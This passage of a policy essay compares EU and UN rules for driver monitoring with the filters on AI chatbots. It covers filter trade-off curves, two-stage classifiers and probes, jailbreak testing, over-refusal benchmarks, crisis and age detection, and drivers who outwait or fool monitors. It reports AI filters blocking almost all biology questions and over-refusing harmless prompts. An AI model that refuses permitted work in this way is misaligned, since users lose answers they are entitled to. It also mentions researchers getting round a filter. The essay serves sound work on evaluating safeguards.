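The European Commission set no numerical limit on false alarms from driver-monitoring systems. A false alarm from an AI filter can keep a user from getting an answer, and a popular chatbot's filter checks hundreds of millions of messages a day. A law that requires such a filter therefore needs numerical limits on both missed detections and false alarms.

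### From a score to a decision

A filter scores each message or answer for how likely it is to be harmful, and flags everything above a threshold the company chooses. Some filters score an answer while the chatbot is still writing it, so one stray high score could cut off a harmless answer. To prevent this, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained part of the filter in *Constitutional Classifiers++* on scores averaged over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words).

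A lower threshold catches more harmful messages and flags more harmless ones. Plotting these two rates against each other for every threshold gives the filter's trade-off curve. A hypothetical service handles a billion messages a day, of which 10,000, or one in 100,000, are harmful. Its filter scores each message from 0 to 100.

| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
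|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6,000 (60%) | 100,000 (0.01%) | |
| 70 | 8,000 (80%) | 400,000 (0.04%) | 150 |
| 50 | 9,000 (90%) | 1,000,000 (0.1%) | 600 |
| 30 | 9,700 (97%) | 10,000,000 (1%) | about 13,000 |

At a threshold of 50, the filter classifies 99.9 per cent of all messages correctly. But it produces 9,000 correct flags and about a million wrong ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is right. Companies let some harmful messages through because each additional one they catch brings more false alarms than the one before, as the last column shows.

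Changing the threshold only moves a service along its trade-off curve between detections and false alarms. To catch more misuse without raising more false alarms, the company has to build a better filter, which shifts the whole curve. Outsiders can tell a better filter from a changed threshold only if they know both error rates.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been unusually open about where it sets its thresholds but less open about the resulting rates. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company's cybersecurity filter blocks anyway. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch. After Amazon researchers found a way round the filter, Anthropic trained a new one that blocks their technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding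 requests.

Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. It retrained the filter in August, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85 per cent fewer biology interventions. The company checked that the new filter still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but the paper gives no miss rate. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the drop came from a better filter and how much from a more lenient one.

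### Checking twice

A company can reduce false alarms by using a second, more accurate filter to recheck whatever the first one flags. Suppose, on the same hypothetical service, the second filter confirms 95 per cent of the harmful messages it checks and clears 99 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Set-up | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
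| First filter alone, threshold 50 | 9,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| First filter at 50, then the second | 8,550 | 10,000 | 46% |
| First filter at 30, then the second | 9,215 | 100,000 | 8% |

The last set-up beats the single filter on both measures. Because the first filter no longer blocks anything by itself, the company can make it very sensitive. The second filter is expensive to run but checks only about 1 per cent of the traffic.

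The arithmetic assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If the same odd phrasing misleads both, the second check helps less. Cunningham and colleagues found that using two different kinds of filter partly solves this problem. One is a probe, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal activity, and the other is a separate language model that reads the text. These two filters' scores on attempted attacks were less alike than those of two separate language models.

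Anthropic has documented its filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons better than most. It trained the first version on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent but required 23.7 per cent more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it also refused an additional 0.38 per cent of a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19.

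Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs. They tested the designs by paying people to look for attacks that would get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
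| Older design, separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage check with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the final design, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5 per cent of it to the second stage. This adds only about 1 per cent to the cost of running a large model. A legislature can more easily require small companies to use a safeguard that adds 1 per cent to that cost than one that adds 24 per cent.

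The other two improvements are less certain. Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent as a drop of 87 per cent, but measured against the 0.073 per cent in the table, the drop is about a third. The 2025 figure came from whole conversations and the later ones from single queries. This may explain part of the gap, since a filter is more likely to be triggered at some point in a long conversation. The evidence on attacks is weak because attackers found only one vulnerability in the final design. If that design were as weak as the older one, they would be expected to find about four in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none.

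The 0.05 per cent figure includes any queries that deserved refusal, but it is still a good estimate of the false-alarm rate because harmful queries are so rare. On the hypothetical service, it would mean 500,000 refusals a day. Only 10,000 of the day's messages are harmful, so at least 98 per cent of those refusals would be mistakes. The rate would still look small to a user, who would get about one wrong refusal in every 2,000 messages.

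### Over-refusal depends on what one counts

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with sets of harmless prompts that look harmful. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on two such sets in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4 and 2.8 per cent of prompts on XSTest, an older set with questions such as how to kill a computer process, and between 15.2 and 45.2 per cent on FalseReject, a newer one. If a law allowed 5 per cent over-refusal "on a recognised benchmark", all six models would pass on XSTest and fail on FalseReject.

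Rates for a single product vary just as widely. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's launch figure that over 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, meaning a switch to a weaker model. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two outside tests. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its index, while Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions. All three figures can be correct, but the first would have been of little use to a biologist because it averages over millions of people who never ask about biology.

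An over-refusal count also depends on whether it includes refusals by filters outside the model. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, that the model's over-refusal rate is among the lowest of any recent model. But Jordan found that most of Opus 5's over-refusals on the OR-Bench-Hard test set came from the separate filter. Similarly, in the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reports very low over-refusal by the model on subjects such as user wellbeing, although the filters around it were blocking nearly all biology. Users experience the model and its filters as one product, so a legal limit should cover refusals by both.

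Companies can also lower their false-alarm rate by changing what counts as harmful. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, reports about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session. Part of the reduction comes from a new policy that lets users search for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier filter blocked. The policy may well be sensible, since defenders need to find vulnerabilities to fix them, but it means that the 60 per cent figure does not measure how much more accurate the filter has become.

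### Recognising a crisis

Suicidal users are far more common on a mental-health app than weapon-makers are on a general chatbot, so a much larger share of a detector's flags can be right there. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Slingshot AI, examined 20,000 real conversations with the company's mental-health chatbot, Ash. Clinicians who didn't know the software's ratings read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found signs of suicide or self-harm risk in 6. A language model used as a judge had flagged those 6 and 5 others, so 55 per cent of its flags were right.

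That is an excellent result for a rare condition, but six cases are too few to establish a detection rate, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 54 to 100 per cent. A smaller share of flags would be correct on a general chatbot. If one conversation in 1,000 showed such a risk instead of one in 100, only about 11 per cent of the same judge's flags would be right.

Stamatis and colleagues also show how a company can use evidence to choose a threshold. They ran the judge four times on each conversation. In September 2025, one positive result was enough to flag a conversation, and the judge flagged 576 out of 10,000. Of these, 318 had only one or two positive results, and none of the 318 involved an at-risk user whom the app had left without crisis resources. For the December sample, they required three positive results, and the judge flagged 224.

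The app's own live detector missed 80 conversations that clinicians confirmed as risky, but the chatbot still offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. Real users also wrote in ways that a test designer might not think of. One had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts, and the detector did not react when this user later wrote only in the code.

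Results on test sets look better, partly because the sets contain so many crises. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that a filter caught 96.7 per cent of suicide cases and correctly cleared 97.8 per cent of the others, and that 87.5 per cent of its suicide flags were right. Judging by the error counts, about one test case in seven involved suicide. If one case in 100 did, and the filter caught and cleared cases at the same rates, 31 per cent of its suicide flags would be right.

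The filter's accuracy also varied by type of crisis. It missed about 8 per cent of eating-disorder cases but less than 1 per cent of threats to other people. An operator in Washington, where the law covers eating disorders, could meet a target for crises in general and still do poorly at detecting eating disorders.

Very small tests are of little use. *Copewell* (2026), which describes a design for a wellness chatbot, reports perfect detection in 30 crisis scenarios, but a detector that misses one case in 20 would still catch all 30 about one time in five. The paper also reports that all of the system's crisis alerts were appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that the system tended to treat exaggerated expressions of frustration as crises.

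### Estimating age

Minors make up a substantial share of many chatbots' users, so age estimation doesn't have the same problem of rare targets. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18 and, if so, apply extra protections. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage setting, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's New Age Radar*. This amounts to a low threshold for classifying users as minors, so some adults are misclassified. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that these adults may have to submit an identity document or a selfie video to a verification company.

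In a hypothetical service with 1,000 users, 100 are minors. Its age-detection system recognises 90 of them and misclassifies 45 of the 900 adults, or 5 per cent, as minors. A third of the people in the teenage setting are then adults. Most of the misclassified adults will probably be just over 18, since people that age write about college and live with their parents. If 60 of the adults are aged 18 to 20 and the system misclassifies 30 of them, their false-alarm rate is 50 per cent, while the rate for older adults is under 2 per cent. A limit of 5 per cent for all adults would permit this, so a rule should also set a limit for each age band. For the same reason, a rule for crisis detectors should set a limit for each language and dialect.

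### What follows a flag

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each one does to the user. Decision theory gives a simple rule for this:

act if p > C ÷ (C + M)

Here p is the probability that the flag is right, C is the harm done by acting on a false one, and M is the harm prevented by acting on a correct one. Suppose responding to a real crisis prevents 1,000 units of harm. If showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does 1 unit of harm, the chatbot should show it whenever the probability of a crisis exceeds 0.1 per cent. A needless police visit might do 300 units of harm, because it can frighten or humiliate the person and sometimes ends violently, so a visit would be justified only if the probability exceeds 23 per cent. The units are arbitrary, and a police visit may prevent more harm than a phone number, but the two thresholds would remain far apart under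 most reasonable assumptions.

Companies can therefore tolerate more false alarms if they choose a milder response. When Fable 5's biology filter triggers, a model with weaker biology skills answers the question instead. This is less disruptive for a student than a refusal, which partly justifies the large safety margin, but it is still a drawback. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

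The mildest response doesn't interrupt the user. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation after every reply and assign it a priority for human review. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. That false-alarm rate is 20 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's latest weapons filter and would be too high for blocking. It may be tolerable for review, since reviewers can start with the most serious cases, though strangers may then read harmless conversations. The 78 per cent also measures agreement with another AI system, which makes mistakes too.

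When a safeguard responds silently, users can't report or appeal false alarms they don't know about, so the developer loses a way of finding its errors. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's help with building advanced language models without showing users when the limit applied. After complaints, it told Fortune in June (2026) that it had made the wrong trade-off and would make the safeguard visible.

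### A floor and a ceiling

A rule for an AI safeguard should set both a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate, because a company could meet the first alone by blocking nearly everything and the second alone by blocking nothing. The figures have to differ by type of harm, since harms vary in how often they occur and in the responses to them. The figures below only illustrate the form.

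| Safeguard | Response | Minimum detection | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons filter | A weaker model answers | 95% | 0.1% of harmless messages |
| Crisis detector | Chatbot shows a helpline and carries on | 95% | 2% of conversations without a crisis |
| Emergency alert | Staff member reads the conversation, then calls for help | None | At most half of calls unnecessary |

The emergency alert has no minimum detection rate because a company struggling to reach one would have to call the police on weaker evidence. Its false-alarm limit applies to the share of calls that are wrong, which is what matters to the police and the people they visit.

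The two rates need different measurements. False alarms are best measured on messages from real use, because nearly all of them are harmless. If reviewers check 3,000 harmless messages chosen at random and the filter has flagged none of them, they can be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent. Detection is much harder to measure this way, because reviewers on the hypothetical service would have to read about ten million random messages to find 100 harmful ones. A regulator therefore needs a test set to measure detection.

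The test set should not be the only evidence, since it will leave out users like the one with the code of shapes and colours. A regulator could also require the method that Stamatis and colleagues used, in which a sensitive judge searches a large sample of real conversations and experts check what the live safeguard missed. The experts also read a smaller random sample to find out what the judge missed. This is practical for crises on a mental-health app, where 600 conversations contained six cases. But the random sample would almost certainly contain no weapons requests, so the regulator would depend on the judge to find them.

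Privacy limits how a regulator can check error rates, much as the closed loop does in cars. Anthropic is introducing a system for businesses in which customers keep the conversations on their own infrastructure and by default do any human review themselves. A regulator would then need error counts from the customers, or permission to run its test set on their installations.

### Objections to fixed limits

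Companies may game any published limit. They could lower their false-alarm rate by counting trivial messages such as "thanks", which filters rarely block, or by reclassifying borderline messages as harmful so that blocking them no longer counts as a mistake. Both methods work only if the company chooses which messages to count and how to define harm. A regulator can set the definitions itself and require separate rates for relevant subjects, such as biology questions, that exclude trivial messages. It can also publish the pass mark but keep the test messages secret. Gaming is a stronger objection to setting only a detection target or only a false-alarm limit than to setting both, because a company that tunes its filter's threshold to meet one will usually do worse on the other.

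The objection from catastrophic harm is more serious. If a single missed request could contribute to a pandemic, M in the formula is enormous, and blocking is justified even when harm is very unlikely. Anthropic reasoned this way when it blocked almost all biology at launch. A high ceiling on false alarms is therefore defensible for the most dangerous subjects, perhaps for a limited period after a new model is released.

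A ceiling on false alarms may still be justified. The harm that a block prevents, M, is small if the user can get the same answer from a textbook or another chatbot. False alarms can also obstruct work that reduces harm, for instance when a filter turns away vaccine researchers. Anthropic reduced its biology interventions by 85 per cent within two months of launch, apparently because it judged that most of them had not been needed. A ceiling that tightened on a fixed date would have required every company to attempt a similar reduction.

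Test sets become outdated quickly. Earlier reports gave GPT-4 a score of 89 per cent on SimpleSafetyTests, but Stamatis and colleagues found that every model they tried scored close to 100 per cent, so a legal standard based on that set would now be very easy to meet. The same general-purpose models still gave potentially harmful answers 18 to 52 per cent of the time on a different set of harmful prompts.

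This is a reason not to name test sets in legislation. The law can set the required rates and require a regulator to replace the test messages every year and raise the minimum detection rate once most products exceed it. The law needs to set a date for these revisions, which the drowsiness rule does not do. The false-alarm limit needs less updating because it applies to whatever people are asking that month.

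## Drivers who switch off, outwait or defeat the warnings

Every driver of a new European car can silence the distraction warning, whereas few chatbot users can turn off the filters that check their messages. Some drivers leave a warning on but learn the least they can do to keep it quiet. Others fit a device that imitates an attentive driver.

### The lawful off switch

The distraction rule obliges makers to provide an off switch. The drowsiness rule only permits one.

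| | Distraction warning | Drowsiness warning |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Compulsory | Optional |
| What the driver can switch off | The warning or the whole system, as the maker chooses | Only the warning |
| When it returns | At every start | At every start, with a possible exception for short stops |
| Effort needed to switch it back on | No limit | No more steps than switching it off |

The drowsiness rule bans drivers from switching off the system, but they may still be able to end the monitoring by silencing the warnings. The European Commission also requires the system to switch itself off in situations the maker defines, and gives a driver's silencing of the warnings as an example.

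The exception for short stops lets carmakers keep the drowsiness warnings off until the driver's door has opened or the car has been off for apparently up to 15 minutes, so a driver who stops the engine at a level crossing doesn't have to silence them again.

The Commission does not explain the off switch in the preamble to either rule. The main reason is probably false alarms. Neither rule limits false alarms, so a driver whose car keeps misreading their face has no other quick remedy. If drivers had to switch the warning back on themselves, many would turn it off once and leave it off. Because it comes back on at each start, it protects drivers who forget to switch it off or don't bother to.

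The drawback is that a silenced warning only has to return when the vehicle is next started, however long the drive. A courier who starts a van 50 times a day has to silence the distraction warning 50 times, while someone setting off on a six-hour drive does it once. This matters more for drowsiness, because the Commission says fatigue mostly sets in on long drives at a constant speed. The distraction rule lets makers add other conditions for the warning's return, such as a time limit, but doesn't require any. Bringing both warnings back after two hours of driving would be a cheap improvement.

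The off switch must reduce safety somewhat, because a few of the drivers who use it will later be distracted or fall asleep. Estimating how much would require records from crashed cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* lists a proposal that would make crash recorders store whether the distraction warning was on and how many seconds had passed since it last sounded, up to 240. Researchers would also need to know how often the warning is off in ordinary driving. If it was off in 30 per cent of crashed cars, the share in ordinary driving would have to be lower to suggest that the warning helps. Surveys like the one by Which?, where 32 per cent of British owners had turned off attention monitoring at least sometimes, are too rough for this comparison.

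### The seat belt that stopped the engine

According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), the United States required carmakers from January 1972 to fit either automatic crash protection, such as airbags, or a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in the front was unbelted. Nearly all chose the buzzer, which had no off switch. Drivers soon found that they could defeat it by fastening the belt behind them or tying a knot in it so that it stayed pulled out.

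For the 1974 model year, NHTSA therefore required an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in the front had buckled up. It checked that they sat down before fastening their belts, so leaving a belt permanently fastened was no longer a workaround. Researchers measured belt use in three studies.

| Where researchers measured belt use | No reminder | Light and buzzer | Interlock |
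|---|---|---|---|
| Rental cars | 23% | 49% and 51% (two versions) | 56% |
| Cars in six urban areas | 23% | 25% (1972 models), 28% (1973 models) | 59% |
| Cars in 19 cities | | 28% | 67% |

The interlock roughly doubled belt use on ordinary roads. In the rental-car study, the only one NHTSA had funded before it introduced the interlock, the buzzer looked almost as effective, probably because people rarely tamper with a rental car. But a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

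Many owners disconnected the interlock, and its effect shrank over time. Owners faced few legal obstacles. In a 1974 letter to Senator Thomas Eagleton, NHTSA explained that the law effectively stopped dealers from disconnecting the interlock before selling a car, but that the agency had no regulations on disconnecting safety devices.

NHTSA's seat-belt interlock requirement lasted 14 months, from 15 August 1973 until the agency deleted it on 29 October 1974, two days after a law prohibited it. Congress also banned continuous buzzers, and NHTSA replaced them with a light and a chime that each lasted four to eight seconds. In a test with rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1 per cent of drivers with an eight-second reminder wore their belts, compared with 12.8 per cent of those with no reminder. That reminder was still the federal standard in 2004, when, according to the National Academies, the 1974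 law prevented NHTSA from requiring anything stronger.

The Transportation Research Board partly blames the backlash on NHTSA's haste in introducing the interlock without adequate field trials. The interlock also caused extreme nuisance alarms, since drivers had to buckle up even to let the engine idle or move the car a few metres. According to Marist Poll, only 11 to 14 per cent of Americans wore belts at the time. The interlock therefore forced a new habit on most of the population, whereas most drivers already accept that they should watch the road.

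American drivers still disliked ignition interlocks decades later. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports a survey in which only 32 per cent favoured them, although more than 80 per cent wanted better reminders.

NHTSA's experience is a strong argument for an off switch. The interlock worked much better than the buzzer, but it provoked a law that kept the agency from requiring even moderate reminders for three decades. Belt use eventually rose to 75 per cent, mainly because states required people to wear belts and the police enforced this. In 2002 it was 80 per cent in states where the police could stop a driver just for being unbelted, and 69 per cent in the others. Where a legislature can't make a safeguard strict without losing public support, it may do better to regulate the behaviour directly.

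### Learning to satisfy the steering wheel

Drivers can also leave a safeguard switched on and adapt to it. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports this behavior in a study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s for a month each to 14 people who had never used partial automation. The cars had Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering within a lane and controlling speed, and cameras recorded the driver and the road.

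Autopilot checked drivers by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel. When it registered too little, it went through four stages:

- a small picture of hands on a wheel, with written instructions and a flashing blue light
- the same picture in red, with one short tone
- two short tones
- a continuous tone, during which the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip

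Autopilot sometimes skipped stages in its sequence of warnings. Drivers could stop the sequence by nudging the steering wheel, turning a small scroll wheel on it or pressing a stalk.

The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Of these, 98 per cent ended at the silent first stage. The other 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

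| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26 per cent and the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 per cent. Drivers let Autopilot remind them more often but usually responded before the warning escalated.

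The turning force was a poor proxy for having hands on the wheel, which was itself a poor proxy for paying attention. In about half the first-stage reminders for which the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel but presumably not turning it enough. A driver reading a phone, meanwhile, could stop a warning by nudging the wheel. Drivers stopped 126 of the warnings with a knee or another part of the body, and 554 with the scroll wheel.

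The drivers learned what the sensor measured. Between the first week and the fourth, the share of time they had both hands off the wheel around a first-stage reminder rose by 33 percentage points. The share they spent looking down or over their shoulder rose by 9 points, and so did the share they spent on phones, food and other things unrelated to driving. They also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, warns against training people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

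One benefit of the learning was that drivers had fewer long lapses, and the risk of a crash generally rises with the length of a lapse. Mueller and colleagues conclude that escalating warnings change behaviour, both immediately and over time. But IIHS points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them does little good. The researchers analysed behaviour only during the warnings and for ten seconds on either side, so the study doesn't show whether drivers in the fourth week paid more or less attention over a whole trip.

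The study also had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The fall in escalated warnings is based on 38 events in the first week and 9 in the last. Darkness and sunglasses hid the driver's gaze in about a third of first-stage reminders. The volunteers were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot, and a month is too short to show what their long-term habits would be. Autopilot did not yet use the car's driver-facing camera for monitoring, and Tesla has since changed Autopilot's safeguards, including through a recall.

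A parallel study by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, found similar behaviour in a different car, a 2017 Volvo S90, which 29 people drove for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system steered and controlled speed but required hands on the wheel. The study compared how often drivers ate, groomed themselves, handled electronics or did similar things with Pilot Assist on and with no assistance.

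All three groups of volunteers were more distracted with Pilot Assist on. The first two groups, of ten people each, became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, of nine, was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time from the start, even though its cars had updated attention reminders. The researchers had recruited this group from people who drove a lot on motorways, so the result doesn't show that the update made things worse. Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, and some may have done so because they wanted to eat or use a phone. In those cases, the system was not the only cause of the distraction.

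The two studies cover 43 drivers and two older systems, so their percentages don't apply to cars on sale today. But drivers can probably learn the pattern of any fixed, predictable check, including those in newer cars. They could also learn the fixed time limits of the EU distraction warning, although they would have less opportunity than with Autopilot because they still have to steer.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2023), a campaign group, objected to the 6-second limit in a letter to the Commission before the rule was final. It called the limit incomprehensible because the limit applies mainly in towns, where drivers meet pedestrians and cyclists. Suppliers had told ETSC that the draft reflected the technology of years earlier, and that cameras could fairly easily detect a driver turning towards the back seat. Their view conflicts with the Commission's description of the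 technology as immature, but it needs some caution because they would gain from stricter rules. ETSC asked for a revision by 2025, two years before the date the Commission chose.

Regulators can make a warning harder to outwait by requiring the system to add up glances away from the road over a longer period, so that looking up briefly doesn't reset the count. Mueller and colleagues also propose testing systems that start warning earlier and escalate faster for drivers who have already triggered many reminders on the same trip. This would need a reasonably accurate sensor, because otherwise drivers who had received several false alarms would get even more warnings.

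### Devices that imitate an attentive driver

A driver who doesn't want to nudge the wheel every few minutes can hang a weight on it. The weight pulls the wheel slightly, and a torque sensor registers this as a hand. Companies have sold such weights as accessories. In June 2018, NHTSA ordered the seller of one, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop marketing and selling it in the United States. Pursuing sellers is sensible because there are far fewer of them than users, and because their products make cheating easy for people who would never design a device themselves. But an order against one company doesn't bind others, and owners can improvise a weight at home.

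A weight on the steering wheel has no effect on a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. To defeat the camera, a driver has to block its view, hide their eyes or show it a fake picture of an attentive face. This usually takes more effort than attaching a weight, and a system that checks both hands and eyes is even harder to fool. But a driver can daydream while facing the road, and both ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) and the UN's rules for partial automation acknowledge that current systems can't detect this.

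One of the EU distraction rule's provisions against interference requires the system to detect when the sensor is covered for more than a short time and to show a constant failure signal. The European Commission's minimum requirement is only that the system react when the sensor registers no light at all. Opaque tape over the lens should trigger the signal, but a cover that lets some light through might not. The car still drives normally with the signal on, so someone who tapes over the camera gets a permanent dashboard light instead of occasional warnings.

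The system may show the driver even less when the camera works but can't see enough of the driver's face, for example because of very dark sunglasses. The maker must inform drivers of such limitations but may do so in writing, presumably in the manual. A driver could then travel all day without effective monitoring and see nothing on the dashboard to indicate the problem.

Makers must also protect the failure signal against simple tampering. Roadworthiness inspectors rely on that signal to check that the system works, so an owner who could easily disable it could hide a broken or disconnected camera. Makers describe the protection to the approval authority in confidence, but they can omit the protection if inspectors have another way to check the system. If the vehicle allows it, inspectors can also check the software through an electronic connection.

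These provisions protect the sensor and the signal, but the rule has no test of whether a photograph, a mask or altered glasses can deceive the system. In the spot-check, the test driver looks where the technical service asks, so a system could pass all 28 measurements and still accept a picture of a face as an attentive driver.

Leaving out a test of resistance to deception is easier to defend for a warning that drivers can lawfully switch off than it would be for an interlock. Pressing a button is simpler than building a fake face, so few private drivers have a reason to deceive the system. The exceptions are people who want the warning to seem active, such as a lorry driver whose employer checks that it is on. If lawmakers removed the off switch or attached a penalty to the warnings, they would need to add this test, because many more drivers would try to deceive the system.

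### Escalation and lockout

Drivers who use partial automation already have a reason to defeat the monitoring, because they can't switch it off and keep the assistance. A driver who wants to look at a phone has to outwait or deceive it. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which the UN Economic Commission for Europe drew up for these systems, therefore requires more than the EU distraction rule. Makers must take "effective measures" against reasonably foreseeable misuse and unauthorised changes to software and hardware. Their systems must monitor both the driver's hands and eyes.

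The regulation also sets the latest times at which a system must respond to a driver who stays disengaged at more than 10 km/h.

| Time since the driver disengaged | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Picture asking for hands on the wheel | Request to look at the road, normally with sound or vibration |
| 8 seconds | | Stronger request |
| 13 seconds | | Alert to take control at once |
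| 15 seconds | Sound or vibration added | |
| 18 seconds | | Car starts bringing itself to a safe stop |
| 25 seconds | Car starts bringing itself to a safe stop | |

Manufacturers may set the system to respond sooner or skip stages. If the system can confirm that the driver is watching the road, it may delay the first hands-on request by up to five seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 650 metres in the 18 seconds before it must begin stopping for a driver who isn't looking.

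Because the warnings escalate, the first one can be mild. A driver who briefly takes both hands off the wheel to open a bottle sees a visual warning and puts a hand back. If the driver has fainted, an alarm sounds and the car eventually stops. Mild first warnings also reduce the risk of startling someone into swerving. But the Tesla study shows that they give drivers time to finish what they are doing.

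The UN regulation allows a later warning than the EU distraction rule but is stricter in several other ways. At motorway speed, drivers can look into their lap for 5 seconds before a warning, compared with 3.5 under the EU rule. But the UN regulation covers every direction that isn't relevant to driving, and the dashboard and instrument panel never count as relevant. Drivers must look back at the road for at least 200 milliseconds before the system treats them as attentive again. Makers also need a strategy for drivers who keep glancing away. They can choose the strategy, such as warning these drivers immediately or requiring a longer look at the road. The EU distraction rule doesn't require one.

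Later amendments rely more on the camera. UNECE members have adopted one that lets some systems skip hands-on requests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). In January 2026, a UNECE working group endorsed rules that would let cars overtake on motorways without the driver confirming the manoeuvre or holding the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs records that Norway welcomed the draft's stronger driver monitoring but worried that the changes would bring assistance too close to full automation. ETSC objects that people are bad at supervising a machine for long periods. Removing the hands-on check means drivers no longer have to nudge the wheel, but it also removes a second source of evidence about them, so the camera's mistakes matter more.

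The strongest response is a lockout, which prevents the driver from reactivating the system until the car is next started. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to impose one if prolonged disengagement has caused the car to begin more than one emergency stop. Autopilot in the Tesla study was stricter and locked drivers out after the first emergency slowdown. All 16 lockouts were the first of their trip, so the UN minimum would have let each of those drivers reactivate the system.

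Lockouts became rarer during the Tesla study, which suggests that drivers wanted to avoid them. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because one driver had most of the lockouts and ten of the 14 drivers had none. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on afterwards, two of them within two seconds at least once, so they may not have understood what had happened. In eight of the nine lockouts where the researchers could see the driver's hands, a hand was on the wheel when the first reminder appeared. Some drivers may have thought they were already complying, although they also failed to respond to the alarms that followed.

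Mistakenly locking a driver out of driver assistance does limited harm. The driver loses an optional convenience and has to steer and control the speed, as drivers of most older cars do. The lockout also addresses the misuse directly, because driving without assistance leaves less opportunity to look at a phone. By contrast, an interlock that stops the engine from starting can strand someone far from home, and owners who need the car every day will look for ways to disconnect it. Regulators can therefore accept a higher rate of mistaken lockouts than of mistaken refusals to start.

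A lockout is less suitable for a driver who was too tired to respond, because after the emergency stop that driver can set off again with no help staying in the lane. The UN regulation requires makers to look for signs such as drowsiness when a driver has given no input for a long time, but neither it nor the EU drowsiness rule can make a tired driver stop and sleep.

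## Users who get around AI safeguards

Carmakers must let every driver turn off the distraction warning, but AI companies mostly reserve looser settings for users who can show that they are, for example, adults or security researchers. Other users can put up with a safeguard, learn to avoid triggering it, or defeat it.

### Looser settings for adults and professionals

An off switch for an AI product's safeguards usually covers only some subjects. An adult mode, for example, can allow sexual content while the weapons filter stays on. Google's Gemini API has let developers who build products on Google's models adjust the filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, but not its core protections for children.

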